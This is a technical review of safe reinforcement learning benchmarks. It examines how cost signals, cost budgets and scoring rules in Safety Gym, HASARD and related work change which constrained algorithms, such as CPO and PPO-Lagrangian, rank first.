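The other variant assigns a cost of 1 to every step that does not take the robot further from the hazard, even if it stands still. At the 0.016 metres per step of the earlier crossing example, that is over sixty times the distance cost, which is at most 0.016. With this larger cost, CPO reached zero violations and PPO-Lagrangian nearly did, but the return of both collapsed and PPO-Lagrangian lost its advantage in return.

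| Training cost and budget | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost, budget 0 | Still violates | Still violates |
| Original cost, budget −0.1 | Almost no violations, large loss of return | Much as at 0 |
| Original cost, budget −1 | No violations, large loss of return | Much as at 0 |
| Distance gained towards a hazard | No violations, poor return | Almost no violations, good return |
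| Same, with refunds for moving away | Still violates | Still violates |
| 1 per step that does not move away | No violations, very poor return | Almost no violations, very poor return |

### Searching for a cost automatically

None of the hand-written costs gave both algorithms zero violations and a good return, so He et al. searched for a better one. They kept the original cost and added a second, computed by a small neural network from the robot's eight lidar readings for hazards or pillars. The network had one hidden layer of four units and 41 adjustable parameters in total, and its sigmoid activation kept the added cost above zero.

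The evolutionary search began with 50 random networks and used each one to train a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent on the Goal task with hazards and the Point robot. It scored each network by the average original cost of its two trained agents. The search made the next generation from the best tenth by adding random noise to their parameters or randomly rescaling them. When more than a tenth reached zero violations, it kept the ones among them with the highest return. The plot of the search in He and colleagues shows seven generations, or about 700 training runs. No network in the first generation reached zero violations, but more and more did in later ones.

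He and colleagues chose the zero-violation network with the highest return, then tested it without further search on five environments they had not used to select it. With the Point robot, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations in the Goal and Push tasks, with either hazards or pillars. Both also reached zero violations with the Car robot. With the four-legged Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian did, because CPO never learned the task with or without the added cost. The added cost lowered the return of both algorithms compared with the original cost alone.

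He et al. name two useful properties of their evolved cost: it is local and dense. Their map of the winning network shows a cost at positions just outside a hazard, so the robot gets a warning before it violates anything. The estimate of approaching danger in the original CPO experiments served a similar purpose. He et al. also tested a simple hand-designed cost that applied within a wider margin around each hazard. The widest of the four margins they tried, labelled "three times", gave zero violations with both algorithms. Its return was much lower than the evolved cost's, but the four margins were picked by hand, while the search for the evolved cost tried about 350 networks and broke ties by return.

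The evolved cost also complicates the explanation of CPO's poor return under the distance cost. For both algorithms, the combined cost stayed above its budget of zero throughout training, because a sigmoid's output is never exactly zero. CPO still learned the task with the Point and Car robots, so an unreachable budget alone is not enough to make it fail. Which behavior the cost penalizes probably matters too. A robot can avoid most of the evolved cost by steering wide of hazards on its way to the goal, but the surest way to avoid the distance cost is to move less.

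The search scored each network on the average result of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, so it favoured costs that suited both. Its success shows that one cost can work for both algorithms, but gives little evidence about which would rank higher under a cost tuned for neither.

### Changing only the size of the penalty

The results for the variant with a cost of 1 per step suggest that the size of a cost can matter as much as its shape. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark built on the video game Doom, includes a direct test of this. It mostly uses graded or counted costs, such as the health an agent loses in a fall or the number of bystanders it kills. One of its baselines, PPOCost, has no budget and subtracts the cost from the reward. The paper reports results with that penalty multiplied by 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 on the easiest level of all six tasks. Each cell below gives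 return, then cost.

| Task | Default budget | Scale 0.1 | Scale 0.5 | Scale 1.0 | Scale 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 16.4 / 9.1 | 3.9 / 1.6 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 128.6 / 92.2 | 42.3 / 19.1 | 25.9 / 6.0 | 17.6 / 2.1 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 94.9 / 50.5 | 57.0 / 23.1 | 18.3 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 109.6 / 41.3 | 86.7 / 33.2 | 64.8 / 24.6 | 30.4 / 8.6 |
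| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 609.7 / 408.4 | 441.6 / 399.1 | 196.9 / 2.3 | 203.5 / 1.2 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 35.3 / 13.3 | 27.9 / 10.3 | 18.4 / 6.4 | 0.6 / 0.2 |

No single scale works in every environment. A scale of 2.0 is too small to keep the agent within budget in Collateral Damage, but large enough to stop it collecting anything in Remedy Rush. In Precipice Plunge, where the agent has to get to the bottom of a cave, raising the scale from 0.5 to 1.0 reduces the cost from 399 to 2.3.

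The paper's formulas may explain why the drop is so sudden. The agent earns 0.05 for each unit of depth and loses 0.1 of health for each unit it falls beyond the first 96. At a scale of 0.5 the two cancel exactly, so a longer fall increases the net reward below that scale and reduces it above. This explanation may fit the results partly by chance, because the returns in this test do not match those in the main results. At a scale of 0.1 the agent scores 610 in Precipice Plunge, while ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, scores 243 in the main table, so scores can be safely compared only within each set of results.

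In the main results, which used a penalty scale of 1.0, the plain penalty sometimes beat the constrained algorithms. In Precipice Plunge it had a return of 238 at a cost of 0.7. PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, the best constrained method within the budget, had a return of 232 at a cost of 44, and PPO-Lagrangian had 147 at 45. In Collateral Damage the same penalty led to a cost of 24, against a budget of 5. A benchmark that tests a fixed penalty at only one scale can therefore make the approach look very good or very bad, depending on the scale, which Tomilin and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily.

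The scale of a penalty does not always matter. In a simulated tutoring system with 25 concepts, *MC-CPO* (2026) tested fixed penalties from 0.05 to 5.0 and found no difference between them.

### More recent comparisons

Few experiments since AutoCost have given the same new cost to more than one algorithm. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, did so in a small gridworld, where an automaton with 22 states tracked how close the agent was to breaking a safety rule. They added a shaping term to the usual one-or-zero cost:

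$$c'_t=c_t+\gamma\,v(q_{t+1})-v(q_t)$$

where $q_t$ is the automaton's state and $v$ rates how dangerous that state is. Terms of this form give earlier warning and, in theory, leave the best policy unchanged.

Two algorithms, QL-λ and RECREG, were each tested with two ways of setting the danger ratings $v$. QL-λ subtracts a penalty from the reward. RECREG trains a separate backup policy on the cost, which takes over when the main policy proposes an action that looks too risky. When the ratings came from a planning calculation on the automaton, QL-λ settled on the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward, while RECREG became slightly unstable and ended somewhat below its best. When the ratings came from the number of steps back to the automaton's starting state, both algorithms improved.

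The contrast comes from how the algorithms use the shaping term. In QL-λ the term competes directly with the task reward and can outweigh it if badly sized, whereas in RECREG it affects only the backup policy. The evidence comes from a single gridworld in an appendix, but the comparison is clean because both algorithms received the same two costs.

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, changes the cost used by CPO and PID Lagrangian by adding an extra cost to states that resemble unsafe states stored in memory. In Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 25, it reduced violations during training while return stayed similar or improved. When they replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, return fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. So the benefit did not come just from making the agent more cautious. However, MICE also adjusts the size of the extra cost to correct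 the cost estimate, so the experiment changes more than the cost signal.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) compares two cost signals within a single method, and its results differ from AutoCost's. It concerns robots controlled by models that take in images and instructions, with a gate that blocks actions it judges unsafe. The gate was trained either on graded severity scores from a vision-language model or on a binary collision signal. On a navigation task with a TurtleBot, the binary signal gave a lower success rate than the graded scores (0.31 against 0.54) and a lower safety cost (2.8 against 6.9). The pattern was the same on a reaching task with a robot arm. The binary signal apparently led to more caution on these two tasks because it gave no information about distance from a collision, so the gate intervened too early. On a task of fetching objects, however, the binary signal gave a higher success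 rate (0.60 against 0.49) and a higher safety cost. Graded costs are evidently not inherently more conservative than binary ones.

### Does the split between CPO and PPO-Lagrangian show an artifact?

In AutoCost, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both fell short of the goal under the original cost with a budget of zero. Under the distance cost, CPO was slightly safer but PPO-Lagrangian was much better at the task, so the results do not show a clear reversal in the algorithms' ranking.

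The distance cost with a zero budget also fails the test for a defensible setting. A designer who wanted a robot to reach goals among hazards could have worked out before training that this rule forbids most useful routes. He et al. call the cost very conservative. CPO's cautious policy was arguably the better solution to the problem as they literally set it, since PPO-Lagrangian got its return by exceeding the budget on the training cost. PPO-Lagrangian looks better only because the final score used the original cost.

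PPO-Lagrangian found a nearly safe and useful policy under the same cost that made CPO useless, so the two algorithms respond differently to the same signal, and excessive caution in the cost explains only part of the results. The gridworld result is stronger evidence of this difference, because the shaping there should not have changed the best policy at all. The two experiments do not show that one family of algorithms is generally more robust, because the method that subtracts a penalty coped better in Safety Gym and worse in the gridworld.

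A fair test would change how easy the cost is to learn from without changing what it permits. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) gives the theoretical basis for one way to do this. If a new cost spreads the same episode total over different steps, the Lagrangian problem and its optimal policies stay the same, but the agent gets more signal to learn from. Any change in ranking would then reflect how well each algorithm learns rather than a stricter constraint.

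A simple approximation in Safety Gym would be to add the version of the distance cost with refunds to the standard indicator cost, whereas He and his co-authors trained on it alone. Each episode's total would then differ from the indicator total only by $\ell_0-\ell_T$, at most a few metres in these arenas, so a budget of 25 would remain nearly as strict as before. Retraining CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on both costs with enough random seeds would show whether they still rank in the same order as under the indicator alone.

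## How the cost budget decides which algorithm ranks first

The usual cost budget of 25 comes from one set of experiments by Ray and colleagues. They state it in a paragraph on hyperparameters, along with the neural network size and the number of steps in a training batch, and give no reason there for choosing it. The budget equals 2.5 per cent of the steps in an episode.

Other researchers then copied the threshold of 25. Ji and colleagues reported the costs in their main results as multiples of it. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) refers to 25 simply as the threshold of earlier Safety Gym work. Eckel and colleagues and Gao and colleagues also used it in most of the experiments described above. A shared threshold makes results from different papers easier to compare, but if 25 happens to suit one kind of algorithm, the results in many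 papers will favor that kind.

### Does safety level off at 25?

Ray and colleagues' argument that safety saturates supports a cost budget of 25 in particular only if something about the danger changes at around 25 unsafe steps. But in Safety Gym, the 26th unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, just as the first did, and neither step damages the simulated robot.

The scoring rules in the same paper are also hard to reconcile with saturation. When two agents are both within budget and have the same return, Ray and colleagues prefer the one with the lower cost rate over training. They defend counting costs even below the budget because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. If that is right, going from 25 unsafe steps to 10 is an improvement, and safety still matters below the budget. A real robot's joints would keep wearing out after training ended, so applying saturation to the finished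 policy and the cost rate to training doesn't seem to resolve the conflict.

### What 25 demands on different tasks

A budget of 25 requires very different changes in behaviour depending on how dangerous the unconstrained agent was. Ji and colleagues trained ordinary PPO on each task. The table shows PPO's cost on six of these tasks and the reduction needed to reach 25.

| Task | PPO's cost as a multiple of 25 | PPO's cost per episode | Reduction needed |
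|---|---|---|---|
| DoggoPush1 | 1.31 | 33 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | 1.93 | 48 | 48% |
| PointButton1 | 6.06 | 152 | 83% |
| PointCircle1 | 8.10 | 203 | 88% |
| CarButton1 | 16.09 | 402 | 94% |
| AntVelocity | 38.33 | 958 | 97% |

On DoggoPush1, an agent trained without a safety constraint would meet a cost budget of 35. On AntVelocity, the unconstrained agent exceeds the speed limit almost all the time and would have to eliminate nearly all of its speeding to meet the budget.

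A larger reduction isn't necessarily harder to achieve. All eight constrained algorithms in the same comparison met the budget on AntVelocity, while four of the eight missed it on PointGoal1. An agent can meet the AntVelocity budget by slowing down, but on PointGoal1 it has to learn where the hazards are before it can avoid them. So a reader can't judge how demanding the test was from either the budget of 25 or the percentage reduction.

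On PointGoal1, which algorithm ranks first also depends heavily on the exact cost budget. These are the four best candidates, with return shown as a share of unconstrained PPO's return. PCPO and CUP are related to CPO, and they project each update back towards the set of safe policies.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Ranks first for whole-number budgets of |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 0.46 | 18 | 19 to 20 |
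| PCPO | 0.71 | 20.5 | 21 to 22 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 | 23 | 23 to 27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 27.5 | 28 and above |

Four different algorithms rank first as the cost budget rises from 20 to 28. The gap between PCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian is tiny, but the gap between CUP and CPO is large. The agents were all trained for a budget of 25 and only rescored at the others, but the results show that ranking first at one budget is little evidence of ranking first at a budget a few units away.

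### Retraining for each budget

Spoor and colleagues retrained for different budgets, which takes more compute. Their study first appeared in 2025 as *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with four navigation tasks and a budget of 25. The March 2026 revision has eight tasks: level 1 of Circle, Goal, Button and Push with the Point robot, and the velocity tasks for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant.

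They began by mapping the trade-off. For each task they trained PPO with 25 different fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1 and 10, and recorded the return and cost of the policies that came out. Plotting one against the other gives an empirical Pareto frontier. They then chose two budgets per task and trained three methods for each budget. One used the fixed multiplier that the map suggested for that budget, and the other two were the gradient update and the PID update. With ten random seeds for everything, the count is

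$$8\times(25+3\times 2)\times 10=2{,}480\ \text{runs}$$

Each run lasted 35 million steps, and the whole study took about 57,000 processor-core hours. Few benchmark studies could use that much computing time, which may be one reason comparisons at a single cost budget are so common.

The study measures how restrictive a budget is by the slope of the frontier at that point. If $R^*(d)$ is the best return achievable within a budget $d$, then on a smooth frontier

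$$\frac{dR^*}{dd}=\lambda^*(d)$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier that solves the constrained problem. The reason is that the multiplier is a price. If one more unit of allowed cost would bring in 3 more units of return, a penalty below 3 per unit tempts the agent to exceed the budget, and a penalty above 3 makes it more careful than it needs to be. The multipliers in the experiments are not slopes in this raw sense, because the training code rescales the reward and cost gradients so that a multiplier of 1 gives them equal weight. They still show the price rising as the budget tightens. Cutting the budget from 25 to 10 raised the fixed multiplier from 2.31 to 4.67 on PointGoal1, and from 0.73 to 2.24 on PointPush1.

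Spoor and colleagues describe three shapes of frontier:

- On PointCircle1 the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then flattens, so extra cost beyond that earns little.
- On PointButton1 the slope is roughly the same everywhere.
- On HopperVelocity the curve is steep up to about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

The frontier on PointCircle1 bends because the return levels off. Past the bend, each further unsafe step is as unsafe as the one before, but the robot gains less return from it. The bend is therefore not the saturation point that the budget is supposed to mark. A designer could still reasonably choose a budget near it, because allowing more unsafe steps would add less return, but this doesn't show that the robot is safe enough at that point. The frontier on PointButton1 has no bend, so it gives no reason to prefer one budget to another.

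### Which method wins at which budget

Among the methods that met the budget, the one with the highest return often changed when the budget changed. On PointButton1 and PointPush1, only the gradient update met a budget of 10, but the PID update ranked first at 25. On PointGoal1, none of the three methods met a budget of 25 on average, so the standard test had no winner.

The results on the velocity tasks are below, with each cell giving return and then cost.

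| Task | Budget | Fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PID update | Best within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6 | 1,683 / 25 | 1,444 / 27 | Gradient |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 429 | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 / 3 | 3,128 / 23 | 3,132 / 30 | Gradient |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 / 410 | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418 | Gradient |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 / 5 | 2,746 / 22 | 2,965 / 17 | PID |
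| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 1 | 3,387 / 28 | 3,332 / 19 | PID |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 | Gradient |

The top-ranked algorithm changes with the budget on three of the four tasks, but many of these changes could be due to chance, even with ten seeds. On Hopper with a budget of 25, the PID update exceeded the budget by less than 2, but its cost had a standard deviation of about 16 across runs, so the standard error of its average was about 5. On Ant with a budget of 400, the gradient update beat the PID update by about 520, but the PID runs had a standard deviation of almost 4,400. Spoor and colleagues also point out that a method that does well on average can still break the constraint in single runs.

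A budget of 400 is also hard to defend as a safety requirement, since it lets the robot break the speed limit 40 per cent of the time, though it is useful for exploring the frontier. The changes on PointButton1 and PointPush1 matter more because budgets of 10 and 25 both seem reasonable, allowing unsafe behaviour on 1 and 2.5 per cent of steps respectively. If the reversal holds up with more seeds, a claim that the PID update is better on those two tasks would be an artifact of the budget, as defined in the background section.

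On Ant, both automatic updates also had a lower return with a cost budget of 400 than with one of 25. Any policy that meets a budget of 25 also meets a budget of 400, so loosening the budget cannot lower the best achievable return. The drop must come from training, either because the multiplier followed a different course or because some runs went badly wrong. The budget therefore affects how well an algorithm learns as well as how much cost its policy may incur, and this effect on learning may differ between algorithms.

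A similar thing happened in *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano. It tested CPO and CUP with budgets of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 on the power used by the hands' motors. CPO did better under the two looser budgets, both in reward and in F1, a score that combines how many of the right keys the hands press with how many of their presses are right. CUP had its lowest F1 under the loosest budget. Neither got its cost below 4.32 within the 5 million training steps. With three seeds per budget, CUP's low F1 at 144 could be chance, but a comparison at that budget alone would make CPO look better against CUP than a comparison across several budgets would.

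Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the PID update with only one configuration, $K_P=K_I=10^{-4}$ and $K_D=0$. Without a derivative term, the controller could not respond early to rising costs. A better-tuned controller might rank first at both budgets on PointButton1. The main results also all use PPO. In a preliminary test on PointCircle1 with five seeds, a Lagrangian version of SAC produced a frontier with a different shape and a worse trade-off than PPO's. Spoor and colleagues add that a steep frontier means the requirement is restrictive, but not necessarily hard to learn.

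### One budget for every task

If a budget of 25 is demanding on one task and lax on another, an obvious remedy is to give each task its own budget. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) set budgets of 5 for three velocity tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button, then repeated the experiments with a budget of 20 for every task.

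The PbCRL paper compares four methods. PPO-Lagrangian was given the true cost and served as a reference. The other three, including PbCRL, had to infer the constraint from comparisons between episodes. Each table cell gives the return, then the true cost.

| Method | Push, budget 35 | Push, budget 20 | Button, budget 40 | Button, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.77 / 36.2 | 1.81 / 19.8 | 8.96 / 38.3 | 2.62 / 18.5 |
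| PbCRL | 3.20 / 34.9 | 1.77 / 20.7 | 8.73 / 37.5 | 1.78 / 19.1 |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 / 41.9 | 1.90 / 28.2 | 9.01 / 50.8 | 1.97 / 25.7 |
| RLSF | 1.07 / 20.1 | 0.73 / 14.4 | −2.01 / 4.3 | −2.73 / 3.4 |

Returns fell sharply on both tasks. PPO-Lagrangian lost 62 per cent of its return on Push and 71 per cent on Button, even though it knew the true cost. Li and colleagues conclude that a uniform budget makes the methods indistinguishable. This is a fair description of the returns on Push, where three of the four methods end up within 0.13 of each other, but it overstates how similar the costs are. PPO-BT still exceeds the budget on both tasks, and RLSF is still far below it on Button, where it had also failed to learn the task at a budget of 40.

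The relative results also changed, in opposite directions on the two tasks. On Button, PbCRL earned 97 per cent of PPO-Lagrangian's return at a budget of 40 but 68 per cent at 20. On Push, it earned 67 per cent at 35 and 98 per cent at 20. The apparent loss of return from inferring the constraint therefore ranges from 2 to 33 per cent, depending on the task and budget. The table for the uniform budget omits the spread between runs, so some of this variation may be noise.

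The cost budget made little difference on the velocity tasks. Raising it from 5 to 20 increased PPO-Lagrangian's return by 7 per cent on HalfCheetah, 6 per cent on Humanoid and less than 1 per cent on Walker2d.

The slope of the frontier is informative within a task, but comparing it between tasks requires first dividing by some typical return. Between the two budgets, HalfCheetah gained about 11.5 units of return per unit of cost, and Push gained about 0.18, so by raw slope the budget is some sixty times more restrictive on HalfCheetah. As a share of the return at stake, it is far more restrictive on Push, where a similar change in cost determined whether the robot got much done at all. Spoor and colleagues found that velocity tasks generally have steeper frontiers than navigation tasks, which they attribute to differences in scale.

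### Who should choose the budget

The case for task-specific budgets is that a uniform one wastes experiments. Li and colleagues argue that a loose budget makes easy tasks meaningless and a tight one makes hard tasks infeasible. They describe budgets that rise with difficulty as a standard protocol. Their argument is persuasive if the purpose of a benchmark is to tell algorithms apart, since a test that every algorithm passes or every algorithm fails doesn't do that.

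Setting the budget by task difficulty is a strange way to express a safety requirement. It allows the robot to be unsafe twice as often in Button, with its moving gremlins, as in Goal, because Button is harder. A factory would not let a robot hit people more often just because its job was difficult. Setting the budget this way means giving up the saturation argument and using the budget to adjust the test. There is nothing wrong with that, but meeting the budget is then little evidence that an agent is safe.

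Task-specific budgets also leave a lot of discretion to the people running the experiments, who usually have their own algorithm in the comparison. A rule that budgets should rise with difficulty fixes their order but not their values, so Push could get 30, 35 or 50. The limits in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) range from 0.08 for a swimming robot to 1,200 for a humanoid standing up. A cost of zero or one per step can't exceed 1,000 over 1,000 steps, so the 1,200 limit must apply to a different kind of cost. Readers can't judge how strict either limit is from the number alone.

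Researchers sometimes change the budget after seeing results. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), agents trained with a budget of 0 on several robot tasks had few failures but learned nothing about the task, so the experiments used 0.1. The new method and the baselines had the same budget, which rules out the most obvious kind of favouritism, but the choice of budget still depended partly on how the agents performed.

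A strict cost budget can favour a new method just as a loose one can. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) used a budget of 0 instead of 25. The Lagrangian methods then did much worse and never reached a reasonable return, which the paper attributes to unstable training, while the new method earned a far higher return at very little cost. A budget of zero is defensible, and it is more natural than 25 for a robot that must not hit anything. But the Lagrange multiplier can never fall at that budget, so the comparison tested Lagrangian methods where they are weakest. The results show that the new method is better at a budget of zero, but not which method is better at 25.

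None of this requires bad faith, and researchers sometimes choose a budget that lowers their own method's ranking. Li and colleagues used a task-specific budget of 5 on Walker2d, where PPO-BT met the limit and earned a higher return than their own method, PbCRL (2,807 versus 2,659). At the uniform budget of 20, PPO-BT exceeded the limit by 0.43, so PbCRL would have ranked first if the limit were applied strictly.

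*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) varied the budget between 2.8 and 3.3 for CPO and PCPO and found that the rate of safe outcomes was highly sensitive to it. One version of CPO was almost perfectly safe at some of these budgets and clearly less so at others. The paper recommends selecting the budget together with the algorithm and the timing of interactions. This makes sense for someone tuning one system, who can adjust the budget and check the actual outcomes separately. In a benchmark, it would give each algorithm the budget that suits it best, so the algorithms would no longer be compared on a shared requirement.

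### Testing at several budgets

A method's authors have less discretion if someone else publishes the budgets beforehand. Spoor and colleagues recommend at least two budgets for each of their tasks, one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. The table lists these beside the budgets that Li and colleagues chose.

| Task | Spoor and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 20, 150 | |
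| Goal | 15, 40 | 20 |
| Button | 50, 150 | 40 |
| Push | 10, 50 | 35 |
| Hopper velocity | 5, 200, 400 | |
| Walker2d and HalfCheetah velocity | 5, 400 | 5 |
| Ant velocity | 5, 400 | |

Both groups chose budgets well above the usual 25 for Button and a strict budget of 5 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and neither chose 25 for any task. This is some evidence that the usual budget is too tight for Button and could be tighter for the velocity tasks. The recommended budgets depend on the algorithm used to produce the frontiers, which was PPO. Early results with SAC suggest that the frontiers could be steep and flat at different budgets for other algorithms, so a budget that separates PPO variants well might not separate SAC variants.

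Testing at more than one budget is already common in offline safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded episodes. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced the practice there in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calling it Constraint Variation Evaluation. They trained each algorithm for several budgets and likened the result to the area under a curve, which summarises performance over a range of settings. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) still reports results over three budgets, for a method that can adapt to different budgets. However, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared all its methods at a single budget of 5, to test how well its algorithm handles small budgets.

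Combining several budgets into one score can hide the differences that the extra budgets were meant to reveal. Liu and colleagues divide each cost by its budget $\kappa$, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero:

$$C_{\text{normalized}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}$$

A normalized cost above 1 means the policy $\pi$ exceeded the budget. Suppose an algorithm has costs of 16, 14 and 24 at budgets of 10, 20 and 40. Its normalized costs are 1.6, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.97, so it counts as safe overall despite going 60 per cent over the strictest budget. Averaging returns also hides differences between budgets, because an algorithm with the best return at a budget of 10 and the worst at 40 can tie with one that is mediocre at both. Reporting each budget in its own column would let readers who need a strict limit pick the algorithm that does best at 10, and let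 readers who can tolerate more risk avoid it.

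## Scoring against the budget: averages, pass-or-fail lines and zero tolerance

A benchmark that sets a cost budget must also decide which costs to average before checking them against the budget, and how to rank agents that exceed it. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it, whatever their returns. Between two agents that meet the constraint and have trained for equally long, one ranks higher if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. If one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, neither ranks higher.

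To combine results from different tasks, they divide each agent's numbers by those of unconstrained PPO in the same environment $E$:

$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{E}},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(10^{-6},\;J_c^{E}-d)},\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{E}}$$

Here $J_r$, $J_c$ and $\rho_c$ are the agent's return, cost per episode and cost rate over training, and the superscript $E$ marks PPO's values. The violation $\bar M_c$ is 0 when the agent is within budget and 1 when it exceeds the budget by as much as PPO does.

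The denominator of the violation makes some tasks count far more than others. An agent with a cost of 33 would exceed the budget by eight unsafe steps per episode on both DoggoPush1 and CarButton1. Given the PPO costs that Ji and colleagues measured, its violation would be about 1 on DoggoPush1, where PPO itself barely exceeds the budget, but about 0.02 on CarButton1.

### Would a softer rule change the 2019 ranking?

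These are the averages over all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, with a budget of 25 and three training runs in each.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

All five algorithms fail if the rule is read literally, since none has a violation of exactly zero. Ray and colleagues therefore accept an average violation within noise of zero. The allowance is needed because the formula counts any cost under budget as zero violation, so runs under budget can't offset runs over it. For example, two runs with costs of 20 and 30 average exactly the budget of 25, but their average violation is positive. With the allowance, both Lagrangian methods pass and CPO fails, although CPO has more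 than twice the return of either. The rule doesn't rank the two Lagrangian methods against each other, because one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate.

Ray and colleagues say that CPO's failure contradicts the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, and infer that the Safety Gym environments are harder than the ones in that paper. Joshua Achiam is an author of both papers, so bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation.

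A softer rule would subtract a penalty for violation and let a high return make up for it:

$$\text{score}=\bar J_r-w\,\bar M_c$$

With a weight $w$ of 0.7, CPO ranks first, scoring 0.37 against TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.32. But CPO leads only in a narrow range of weights, from about 0.58 to 0.79. Plain TRPO, which ignores cost, ranks first at lower weights, and TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first at higher ones. The higher weights include 1, a natural choice because it gives unconstrained PPO a score of exactly zero.

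The results look different when split by robot. Each cell below gives return, then violation, except in the last two columns, which give the score with a weight of 1.

| Robot | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO's score | TRPO-Lagrangian's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.005 / 0.353 | 0.565 / 0.014 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Car | 0.794 / 0.361 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Doggo | 0.552 / 1.065 | 0.054 / 0.019 | −0.51 | 0.04 |

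CPO leads with the Point and Car robots and loses overall only because of Doggo, where it was slightly further over budget than PPO. TRPO-Lagrangian hardly learned the Doggo tasks, so its low violation there is not much of an achievement.

The softer rule's serious drawback is that it applies a fixed penalty after training, and someone has to choose $w$ with as little to go on as a designer choosing a fixed penalty for training. But the strict rule is hard to justify for a requirement like wear on a joint, because it ranks an agent with a cost of 26 below a motionless one, even though 26 is barely worse than 25. Both rules seem defensible for Safety Gym's imaginary hazards, so the order of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on the Point and Car tasks is partly a result of using the strict rule.

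### What an average cost can hide

A policy that incurs no cost in 24 episodes and a cost of 625 in the 25th averages 25 per episode, which meets the budget exactly. The strict rule therefore ranks it above a policy that incurs a cost of 26 in every episode.

Averaging can also hide a bad training run. Suppose the budget is 25 and three runs of an algorithm produce policies with costs of 0, 0 and 75. Ray and colleagues' formula computes the violation for each run before averaging, so the third run's violation would still count. Ji and colleagues report the average cost as a multiple of the budget, so the three runs together would score 1.00 and pass.

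A pass-or-fail line also turns small differences in cost into large differences in rank. Of the 208 results for constrained single-agent algorithms in Ji and colleagues' main table, 25 are within 2.5 unsafe steps per episode of the line, a margin of 10 per cent. On AntCircle1, CUP was the only one of the eight algorithms to pass, with 60 per cent of PPO's return. TRPO-Lagrangian had 65 per cent but exceeded the budget by 1.25 steps in 1,000. That difference may be smaller than the noise between runs, as the near misses in Spoor and colleagues' study were.

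### Discounted costs and undiscounted budgets

An algorithm has to compare some estimate of cost with the budget during training, and the two numbers need to be on the same scale. A policy with a steady cost of 0.025 per step has a total of 25 over 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total is only

$$\sum_{t=0}^{999}0.99^{t}\times 0.025\;=\;0.025\times\frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99}\;\approx\;2.5$$

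If an algorithm compared this discounted total with a budget of 25, it would let the robot be unsafe on a quarter of all steps.

Ji and colleagues define their constraint with discounted costs but score finished agents on undiscounted episode totals. In practice, though, existing implementations commonly balance reward against the constraint using the costs of completed episodes, according to *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026). A Lagrange multiplier updated this way responds to the same quantity as the final score. The discount still affects the learned estimates of which actions lead to cost, so the agent may give too little weight to dangers far ahead.

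Some algorithms do constrain the discounted cost, and for these the designer has to convert the budget. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses the formula

$$d_\gamma=q\,\frac{1-\gamma^{N}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $q$ is the permitted share of unsafe steps and $N$ is the length of an episode. Its own experiments allow 10 per cent, which gives a discounted budget of 10. The usual 2.5 per cent would give 2.5.

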